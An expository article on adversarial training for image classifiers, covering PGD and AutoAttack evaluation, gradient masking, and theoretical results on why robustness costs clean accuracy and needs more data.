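# Adversarial training: why it costs accuracy, why robustness generalises poorly, and how the proposed remedies compare

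## What adversarial training does and what it costs

Adversarial training trains a neural network so that small, deliberate changes to an input do not change its answer. It is needed because an attacker can usually make an ordinary image classifier mislabel a picture by shifting its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. An input altered within a set limit so that the model gets it wrong is called an *adversarial example*. Adversarial training generates these examples throughout training and trains the network on them with their correct labels.

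Adversarially trained networks withstand attacks that leave ordinary networks with almost no correct answers. However, they make more mistakes than ordinary networks on unaltered images, and much of their robustness on training images does not carry over to new ones. These two problems are separate, and stating either one exactly requires some formal definitions.

### Loss and budget

A classifier turns an input x into one number per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the largest. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Training also needs a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on an example. The usual choice is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y:

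$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Here z stands for the logits and p for the probabilities. Suppose three classes have logits 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The cross-entropy is 0.14 if the first class is correct and 2.14 if the second is. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to minimise the average cross-entropy over the training set.

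Several later methods also compare two sets of probabilities with each other, typically those for a clean picture and those for its attacked copy. For this they use the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the two sets agree and grows as they part:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If an attack moved the logits above from (4, 2, 0) to (2, 3, 0), the KL divergence between the clean and attacked probabilities would be 0.82 when computed as KL(clean ‖ attacked) and 0.98 when computed as KL(attacked ‖ clean). A loss built on KL divergence therefore has to specify the order.

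The *perturbation budget*, ε, limits how much the attacker can change the input. In the most common version, the attacker may change each input value by at most ε in either direction, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change to the whole input. (Another version, the ℓ2 budget, limits the overall length of δ.) Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, for which the usual budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of each colour value.

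A linear classifier with two features shows how an attacker's budget affects the label. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, and a positive score means "yes". The input (0.3, 0.2) scores 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.1 does best by lowering the first and raising the second, which gives (0.2, 0.3) and a score of 0.1, so the label is still "yes". With a budget of 0.2, the attacker can reach (0.1, 0.4), which scores −0.2 and flips the label. In general, a budget of ε can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 3ε, so this input is safe up to a budget of about 0.133. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, which is roughly why changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

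### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a single formula, which nearly all later work takes as its starting point:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the change to a labelled example, within the budget, that maximises the loss L. The outer part chooses the weights θ that minimise the average of those worst losses over the data distribution 𝒟. If the worst loss around an input is small enough, no allowed attack can succeed there, so a good solution would amount to a guarantee against such attacks.

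For the linear classifier the inner maximum has an exact answer, the one worked out above. For a deep network there is no such formula, and one has to search. The standard search is *projected gradient descent*, PGD (strictly an ascent, since it raises the loss). It goes as follows:

1. Start from the input, or better, from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells for each pixel value whether raising it would raise the loss.
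3. Keep only the signs of the gradient, and move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: pull any value that has strayed further than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and keep it within the range of valid pixel values.
5. Go back to the gradient computation and repeat for a set number of steps.

On the linear example, with a budget of 0.1, steps of 0.05 and a start at the input itself, PGD moves from (0.3, 0.2) to (0.25, 0.25) and then to (0.2, 0.3), which is the worst point within the budget. A third step would reach (0.15, 0.35), and the projection would return it to (0.2, 0.3). The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes a single step of 0.1 and reaches the same point. FGSM is exact for a linear model, but the gradient of a deep network changes as the input moves, so several small steps usually find a worse point than one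 large step. The number after an attack's name is the number of steps, so PGD-20 takes twenty.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, or even to end near it, because the loss is generally not a concave function of the input, as Robey (2024) points out in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar loss values, without outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and it is good evidence but not proof.

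The outer minimisation is then almost ordinary training. For each batch of training images, PGD produces an attacked copy of every image, and the network updates its weights to lower the cross-entropy on only the attacked copies. This baseline is called *PGD-AT*. It is justified by Danskin's theorem, an optimisation result which implies that the gradient at the worst-case input also gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds here, but the loss on attacked examples still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

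### Data sets and networks

CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, with 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels.

Most of the networks are residual networks (ResNets), in which each block of layers adds its output to its input; ResNet-18 has 18 layers. WideResNets have the same design with more channels in each layer; WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers and is ten times the standard width.

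Generating the attacks takes far longer than the rest of training, because every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. In Robey's code, one pass over the CIFAR-10 training set with a ResNet-18 took 28.1 seconds in ordinary training and 287.9 seconds with PGD. Training on one-step FGSM examples is much faster, but Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets the network fits only the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and has no resistance to PGD. Robey's FGSM-trained ResNet-18 still classified 40.7% of test images correctly under PGD-20, perhaps because he kept the checkpoint that did best under attack on held-out images. PGD training reached 48.1% under the same attack and was also 11 percentage points more accurate than FGSM training on clean images.

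### Why the choice of attack matters

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget, and the figure is incomplete without the name of the attack. When an attack fails on an image, a better attack might still succeed, so robust accuracy measured by running an attack is an upper limit on the true figure, and weaker attacks give higher limits.

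The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues built in 2017 had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20, with only the attack changed. Measured accuracy still depends on the attack in newer networks. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked a much stronger WideResNet-28-10 and measured 70.28% accuracy with one refined form of PGD and 67.29% with another. The stronger attack took about seven times as long, which partly explains why researchers are tempted to use the weaker one.

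The common remedy is *AutoAttack*, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* so that researchers wouldn't have to tune an attack by hand for each new defence. It consists of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets its own step size. APGD starts with steps of twice the budget. At intervals, it checks whether fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or whether the best loss has stalled. If either is true, it halves the step and resumes from the best point found. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other is *targeted*, meaning that it pushes the image towards a particular wrong class, and it repeats this for nine such classes. The third attack, FAB, also targets nine classes in turn,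 but searches for the smallest change that moves the image across the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It makes up to 5,000 queries and uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

The reason for including an attack without gradients is *gradient masking*, the condition in which a model's gradients mislead the attack, so that the model looks more robust than it is. It can arise from something as trivial as the scale of the logits. Take the logits (4, 2, 0) again and multiply them by 100. The network's decision is the same for every input, and so is its real robustness. But the probability of the runner-up class is now about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the input is

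$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

and with the correct class at probability 1 and all the others at 0, every term vanishes. PGD has no direction to follow and stays where it started. The image survives the attack, and the evaluation counts it as robust.

Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a published defence for CIFAR-10, and PGD on cross-entropy was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no decision, made the same attack work. As a more general fix, they proposed that the attacker maximise the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR) instead. For a correctly classified image, DLR is minus the top logit's lead over the second, divided by its lead over the third. It is −2/4 = −0.5 for (4, 2, 0) and also −0.5 for (400, 200, 0), so the defender gains nothing by scaling up the logits.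 AutoAttack's targeted APGD uses a variant of this ratio.

Average robust accuracy over 43 models was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD attack on cross-entropy, 54.00% under APGD on the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD on the DLR loss. Most of the overstatement therefore came from the choice of loss, and comparatively little from the step size. When Croce and Hein ran the full AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10%. They propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. The robust accuracy it measures is still an upper limit on the true value, though a more trustworthy one than earlier attacks gave.

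### The two costs

A reasonable attack lets us measure how much robustness adversarial training adds and how much accuracy it loses. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, trained ResNet-18 networks with PGD-AT on three data sets, using ten PGD steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Robey's experiments, which use the same type of network and the same budget, provide the comparison with ordinary training.

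| ResNet-18, accuracy in % | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training (Robey) | 94.0 | 0.01 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training (Robey) | 83.8 | 48.1 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT (Wang and Liu) | 82.92 | 50.61 | 46.74 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT (Wang and Liu) | 56.56 | 28.80 | 25.02 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PGD-AT (Wang and Liu) | 46.32 | 21.58 | 17.07 |

*Lost clean accuracy* is the difference in accuracy on unaltered test images between an ordinarily trained network and an adversarially trained one. Wang and Liu's adversarially trained network scores 82.92%, 11 points below the 94.0% of Robey's ordinarily trained one, though some of that gap may come from differences between the two training set-ups. Within Robey's own code the loss is 10.2 points, with the share of clean images misclassified rising from 6.0% to 16.2%. Bigger networks lose accuracy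 too. The WideResNet of Mądry and colleagues fell from 95.2% to 87.3%.

The robustness gained in exchange for the lost accuracy is also far from complete. Of every 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the PGD-AT network of Wang and Liu misclassifies about 17 without any attack. It classifies another 36 correctly when they are clean but incorrectly when AutoAttack alters them, and about 47 correctly in both cases.

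*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the *robust generalisation gap* as robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set, under the same attack. The gap compares one network's accuracy on training and test images, whereas lost clean accuracy compares two networks on the same images. Either problem can occur without the other. A network that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" scores 10% on both sets, with or without an attack, so its gap is zero even though its clean accuracy is very low. Mądry and colleagues saw very small networks collapse to a single answer in this way when they trained them against PGD. A network that had learned its training images perfectly, even under attack, could in principle do well on clean test images and still have a very large gap.

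Robust accuracy must be measured with the same attack on the training and test sets, because changing the attack can shift the result by more than the gap between them. For Wang and Liu's CIFAR-10 network, switching from PGD-20 to AutoAttack lowers robust test accuracy by 3.9 points. Luo and colleagues report a gap of only 2.86 points for their own method on CIFAR-10, using PGD-10 on both sets. They designed this recent method partly to shrink the gap, so the figure is weak evidence about plain PGD-AT. Even so, the same method leaves a gap of 8.72 points on the full ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

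The gap also depends on when training stops. Late in a long run, robust accuracy on test images often falls while robust accuracy on training images is still rising, which is called *robust overfitting*. Wang and Liu's PGD-AT figures in the table are averages over three runs, taken from the checkpoint with the highest PGD-20 accuracy in each run, so they do not include any later decline.

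## Proofs about clean accuracy under unlimited data

Adversarial training might reduce clean accuracy because the training set is too small, the network is too small, or gradient descent ends in a poor solution. In each of these cases, more resources could recover the accuracy. But for some kinds of data, the most robust classifier may be less accurate on clean inputs, and then no amount of data would help. Theorists isolate this possibility by assuming unlimited data, which amounts to knowing the exact probability of every input and label.

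With that knowledge, a classifier achieves the highest possible clean accuracy by picking the more likely class at each input. This rule is the *Bayes classifier*. The *robust Bayes classifier* is the rule with the highest robust accuracy at a given budget. The proofs below concern when these two rules differ and how much clean accuracy the robust one gives up.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

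Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a small artificial problem in which the two rules have to differ. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

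The first feature is strong and matches the label with probability p. The other d features are weak. Each is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted very slightly towards the label.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when it lands more than three standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction. A classifier that averages the weak features and ignores the strong one is therefore right on 99.87% of clean inputs.

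An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can lower each weak feature by 0.06 when the label is +1 and raise it by 0.06 when the label is −1. This moves the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

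One might hope for a cleverer rule that scores well on both counts. Tsipras and colleagues proved that there is none. If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then against any budget ε ≥ 2η

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

In the proof, the attacker can give the weak features of a +1 input exactly the same distribution as those of a clean −1 input. An attacked +1 input whose strong feature is right then looks just like a clean −1 input whose strong feature is wrong, so no classifier, however complex, can tell them apart.

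To turn this into the bound, let s be the probability that the classifier sides with the strong feature when the weak features come from the other class. Let q be the probability that it goes against both when they come from the same class. On clean inputs the strong feature and the weak ones point the same way with probability p, so

$$\text{clean error} = p\,q + (1-p)\,s \le \delta$$

The attack reverses the weak features. If the strong feature is right, the classifier is now correct only when it sides with the strong feature, and if the strong feature is wrong, only when it goes against everything:

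$$\text{accuracy under this attack} = p\,s + (1-p)\,q$$

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives ps + p²q/(1 − p). Because p ≥ 0.5, this is at least as large as the accuracy under attack, which proves the bound.

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The best attainable robust accuracy here is 95%, and a classifier that reaches it has at most 95% clean accuracy. The Bayes classifier, which combines the average with the strong feature, reaches about 99.95% clean accuracy, so the best robustness at this perturbation budget lowers clean accuracy by about five percentage points. More data cannot reduce this loss, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the probabilities.

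The result depends heavily on the budget being at least twice the weak features' mean. With a budget of 0.01, the averaging classifier is still 97.7% accurate under attack, which is better than the strong feature alone. The two are equally accurate at a budget of about 0.0136, and at 0.03 the averaging classifier's accuracy is down to 50%.

Tsipras and colleagues also showed that adversarial training finds the robust rule in this problem. They analysed a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss (the loss of support vector machines), for η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at budgets of 2η or more. Adversarial training sets the weight of every weak feature to zero, which gives clean and robust accuracy of p. It does so because a unit of weight on a weak feature adds η on average to the margin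 (the amount by which the score favours the correct class) but lets the attacker subtract the larger amount ε.

They looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. This fits the model closely, though a linear classifier on two digits is about the most favourable case. Their CIFAR-10 networks at least showed the expected drop in clean accuracy, from 92.2% at a training budget of zero to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

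### Nakkiran's reply

People seem to classify pictures both accurately and robustly. If they do, an accurate and robust classifier for pictures exists, and the artificial problem above is a poor guide to picture classification. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) starts from this observation and proposes that the conflict may instead arise because the classifiers we search through are too simple.

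In his first example the input has n coordinates, each of which independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. The budget is 1/2. If n is 40,000, the sum of the coordinates has a mean of 800 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign is right on 99.997% of clean inputs. But an attacker who moves every coordinate by 1/2 against the label shifts the sum by 20,000, which makes its sign wrong virtually every time.

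Linear classifiers cannot escape this. One that uses a single coordinate is safe from the attack, because a change of 1/2 does not flip a sign, but it is right only 51% of the time. Adding coordinates buys clean accuracy and gives the attacker more to push on. Nakkiran proved that for every classifier that adds up some subset of the coordinates,

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

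where γ is a positive constant that does not depend on n. As the clean error goes to zero, the robust error has to approach 100%.

A slightly more complex rule removes the conflict. It rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, then adds the results. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so the rule scores 99.997% under attack as well.

Nakkiran admits that rounding is a rather special trick, and his second example blocks it. The input contains a string of random bits z, and the label is g(z), where g is a function so hard to compute that no program does noticeably better than guessing unless it runs for a time exponential in the length of the string. One extra coordinate gives the answer away, but only as a value of size ε. A standard classifier reads that coordinate and is always right. An attacker with budget ε can overwrite it, and a robust classifier then has to compute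 g. Such a classifier exists and makes no errors, but it is exponentially more complex than the standard one. Nakkiran grants that nature is unlikely to produce such data. He suggests that a function which is merely hard for networks of a given size would have the same effect on those networks. (How many parameters robustness needs is a separate body of theory, taken up in the next section.)

These examples are consistent with the result of Tsipras and colleagues because the data are different. In Nakkiran's first problem, any two distinct inputs differ by 2 in some coordinate, so with a budget below 1 each attacked input has only one possible original. In the data of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features take continuous values, and an attacked input could have come from either class. Their bound therefore applies to every classifier, including those that round their inputs, although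 later papers sometimes describe it as a result about linear classifiers.

Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than trained networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. Even where a perfect classifier exists, a network may in practice get part of its accuracy from brittle features and lose that part when trained to be robust. I think this second point is stronger because it doesn't depend on how well people do on benchmarks, but it is no longer a claim about what is possible with unlimited data.

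### How far the decision boundary moves

Nakkiran showed that removing the limit on complexity can help, and Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, asked how much conflict can remain once there is no limit at all. They allow any division of the input space into a "yes" region and a "no" region. Let A₀ be the "yes" region of the Bayes classifier and A_ε that of a robust Bayes classifier with budget ε. Their theorem bounds the distance between the two:

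$$d(A_\varepsilon, A_0) \le C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} \qquad\text{and, if the boundary of } A_0 \text{ is smooth,}\qquad d(A_\varepsilon, A_0) \le C_1\,\varepsilon$$

The distance d is the *Hausdorff distance*, the furthest that any point in either region lies from the other. The theorem applies within any bounded part of the input space. The first bound holds even if the boundary has corners, but the second requires the boundary's direction to change only gradually, in a sense that depends on how one measures the attacker's budget.

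The theorem also assumes that each class has a continuous probability density and that at least one of the two densities is positive at every point. Near the boundary, the densities may change only at a bounded rate, and the gap between them must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. This last condition excludes data for which the two classes are almost equally likely over a wide area.

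An attacker can succeed only on inputs within ε of the boundary. When ε is small, robust error is roughly clean error plus ε times the boundary's length, with more weight where inputs are dense. The robust Bayes classifier's boundary moves because shortening it can reduce robust error. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with a "yes" region that ends in a sharp corner. Clipping the corner to a depth r shortens the boundary by an amount of order r, which reduces robust error by order εr. The clipped area is of order r² and the density gap inside it is of order r, so clipping also adds clean error of order r³. The reduction and the added error balance when r is of order √ε. In a simplified calculation for a disc of radius 1, shrinking the radius by r reduces robust error by 2πεr but adds about πr² of clean error, so the best r is ε. Both calculations are heuristic, but they suggest that the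 rates in the theorem cannot be improved.

The theorem bounds the distance between the two boundaries, but the extra clean error also depends on how much data lies between them. The conditions on the densities make it possible to bound that error too. The extra error is the density gap added up over the strip between the boundaries. If the strip has width w, the gap inside it is at most proportional to w, so the extra error in a bounded region is at most of order w². This is order ε² for a smooth boundary and order ε for one with corners. In the smooth case, halving a small budget should therefore cut the worst-case loss of clean accuracy to about a quarter.

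The constants limit what the bounds imply about images. An earlier bound by two of the three mathematicians was of order ε^{1/(d+2)}. For the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, this is 0.999, which is almost uninformative. The new rates do not worsen with dimension in this way, but their constants still grow, and in the smooth case C₁ is typically proportional to d. For CIFAR-10, d times ε is about 96, while no two images can differ by more than 1 in any pixel value, so the bound would be informative only if the rest of the constant were below about 0.01. It shows that the accuracy lost to robustness vanishes as the budget shrinks, but not how much is lost at 8/255.

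### An exact trade-off curve

The clean accuracy lost to robustness is known exactly for *Gaussian mixtures*. In a two-class mixture, the inputs of class y follow a normal distribution with mean yμ, and both classes share a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derived the best robust classifiers for mixtures of two and three classes. For two classes the best robust rule is linear, and *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) confirms by proof that no non-linear rule does better.

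When the classes are equally common and the attacker may move the input by a total length of up to ε (the ℓ2 budget), the best robust rule takes the sign of hᵀx, with

$$h = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{where } \tau \ge 0 \text{ solves } \; \tau\,\|h\|_2 = \varepsilon$$

If the features are independent, feature i gets the weight μᵢ/(σᵢ² + τ). Without an attacker τ is zero, and a feature with a tiny mean can still have a large weight if it hardly varies. A larger budget raises τ, which takes weight away from such features and leaves it with those whose means are large. The accuracies are

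$$\text{clean} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top h}{\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma h}}\right), \qquad \text{robust} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top h - \varepsilon\|h\|_2}{\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma h}}\right)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Consider two features, one with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, the other with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. The second is the more reliable of the two on clean data, since its mean is two standard deviations from zero, but it is also far easier to overturn. The formulas give these values:

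| ℓ2 budget ε | Bayes classifier, clean (%) | Bayes classifier, robust (%) | Robust Bayes classifier, clean (%) | Robust Bayes classifier, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| 0.1 | 99.4 | 95.5 | 99.1 | 96.4 |
| 0.2 | 99.4 | 81.5 | 96.6 | 92.3 |
| 0.3 | 99.4 | 53.7 | 95.1 | 89.8 |
| 0.5 | 99.4 | 6.5 | 94.3 | 85.1 |

Raising the budget from 0 to 0.1 lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 points, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers it by another 2.5. This slow start is expected if the loss in accuracy is of order ε². The curve flattens at larger budgets because the rule already relies mostly on the first feature, which would give 93.3% accuracy on its own.

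If both features had the same standard deviation, there would be no trade-off. Every weight would be divided by the same number, and the sign of hᵀx would be the same at every budget. Clean accuracy would therefore stay the same as the budget grew, and only robust accuracy would fall.

### A trained model that pays the price

These formulas describe ideal classifiers. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that training leads to them for a simplified *transformer*, the kind of network that underlies language models. The simplified version is linear, meaning it leaves out the softmax in the step where the network compares the parts of its input.

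Kumano's model learns from many Gaussian-mixture problems at once. The problems share μ and Σ, but each has its own random rotation of the input space. For each problem, the model receives clean, labelled examples and one attacked input to classify. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it must infer a new problem's rotation from that problem's examples alone.

With unlimited training problems and unlimited examples per problem, the adversarially trained model reaches the best robust accuracy that any classifier could have on each new problem. Its clean error, however, exceeds the lowest possible value by

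$$C = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu^\top h}{\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma h}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu}\right)$$

C is positive whenever the budget is positive and μ has components along directions with at least two different variances. If all those variances are equal, C is zero, as in the example above. The theorem also assumes that Σ has no direction of zero variance, that the budget is smaller than the length of μ, and that the model has at least as many layers as there are different variances involved. Finally, it assumes that training finds an exact minimum of a suitable smooth loss, such as the logistic loss.

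More data does not reduce the loss in clean accuracy, but the loss goes to zero as the budget ε does, which is consistent with Morris and colleagues. In this problem, the ideal standard and robust decision boundaries are both flat, and the angle between them shrinks with the budget.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers, with the softmax restored, on two-class problems made from photographs. On classes absent from training, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% with Tiny-ImageNet and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. With Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, and clean accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%. These models had limited data, so it is unclear how much of either loss in clean accuracy would remain with unlimited data.

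### Which assumptions decide the outcome

Whether robustness reduces clean accuracy depends largely on whether the class can still be determined from an attacked input. In Nakkiran's first example, each attacked input has only one possible original, so a sufficiently complex classifier can be robust without losing clean accuracy. If the attacker can make inputs from the two classes identical, added complexity does not help, and the proofs for the strong-and-weak-feature problem and for Gaussian mixtures hold for every classifier. For photographs, the answer depends on how far apart pictures of different classes are relative to the attack budget, which has to be measured.

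The effect of shrinking the budget depends on whether the dimension is held fixed. Morris and colleagues hold the data fixed and let the budget shrink. If we do the same with the 10,000 weak features, the conflict fades. At a budget of 0.01, the best robust rule has at least 97.7% clean accuracy, because the averaging rule already has that much robust accuracy. If we instead add more weak features and set η = 3/√d to keep their combined strength constant, the full conflict appears at a budget of 6/√d, which is 0.06 for 10,000 features and 0.006 for a million. So for any budget, however small, there is a problem with enough features where robustness requires a large loss of clean accuracy. This is consistent with the bounds of Morris and colleagues, because their constants can grow with the dimension.

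Class imbalance can create a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy even when a single feature carries all the information. Dobriban and colleagues found that this trade-off grows in Gaussian mixtures as the classes become less balanced. Suppose the feature has mean +1 or −1 and standard deviation 1. With equally common classes, the best threshold is zero at every attack budget below 1, so robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy. If 90% of inputs belong to the positive class, the best clean threshold is −1.10. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 effectively moves the means to +0.5 and −0.5, which makes the feature less informative, so the best rule relies more on the class frequencies. The best robust threshold is therefore −2.20, and using it lowers clean accuracy from 93.0% to 91.1%. The loss is entirely in the rare class, where clean accuracy drops from 46% to 12%, while in the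 common class it rises from 98.2% to 99.9%.

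## Proofs about limited data and limited network size

The proofs so far assumed full knowledge of the data, but a real network learns from a finite sample and has a finite number of parameters. Limited data can leave a classifier robust only on its training points. It can also lower clean accuracy, even on problems where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Separately, a network of limited size may be unable to represent a robust solution at all.

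### How many samples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the number of examples needed for clean and for robust accuracy on a Gaussian mixture with two equally common classes:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta,\; \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$$

The coordinates of θ have a typical size of 1, and the noise σ may be as large as a constant times d^{1/4}. The learner has to infer θ from labelled examples.

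A single example is enough for clean accuracy. Given one pair (x, y), the classifier uses w = yx as its weights and labels new inputs by the sign of the weighted sum. If d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5, each weight is mostly noise. But the noise largely cancels over 10,000 coordinates, so the classifier correctly labels more than 99.9% of clean inputs.

An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.5 can lower the score by up to 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. The noise does not cancel in this sum, which is about 40,700. The attacker can therefore subtract about 20,300 from a score that averages 10,000, and the rule fails on practically every input. With the true θ as weights, the attacker could subtract only 5,000, and the rule would almost never fail. So a robust classifier exists, but one example is not enough to find it. Averaging yx over ten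 examples reduces the noise enough for 99% robust accuracy. In a million dimensions, with σ scaled up in line with d^{1/4}, one example still gives 99% clean accuracy, but the averaging rule needs about 60 for the same robust accuracy.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this growth is unavoidable. For budgets between d^{−1/4}/4 and 1/4, the averaging rule reaches 99% robust accuracy with a constant times ε²√d examples. No learning algorithm of any kind gets much above 50% if

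$$n \;\le\; c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

where c is a constant. At a fixed budget, robust learning needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to the logarithm.

In the proof of the lower bound, the attacker has the same data as the learner, and each coordinate of θ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best guess for θ is a vector z. Given the data, new positive inputs are normally distributed around z and new negative ones around −z, with the same spread. If no coordinate of z exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract z from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so every classifier is wrong half the time. The coordinates of z have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d such values is about √(2 ln d) times that. The attack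 therefore works when n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 ln d), where σ² is of order √d.

In the strong-and-weak-feature problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker could make the classes look alike even to someone who knew the distribution. Here the attacker can do this only while θ is uncertain. As n grows, z approaches θ. Most of θ's coordinates are too large for the attacker to cancel, so the attack stops working.

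The extra factor of √d depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs in which each coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with a class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more training examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate, as in Nakkiran's first example, needs only one training example for any budget below 1. MNIST resembles this case because its handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training examples needed there. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The number of examples needed also depends on the separation between the classes. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) derives a bound that does not depend on the dimension when a linear rule can separate the classes by more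 than the attack radius.

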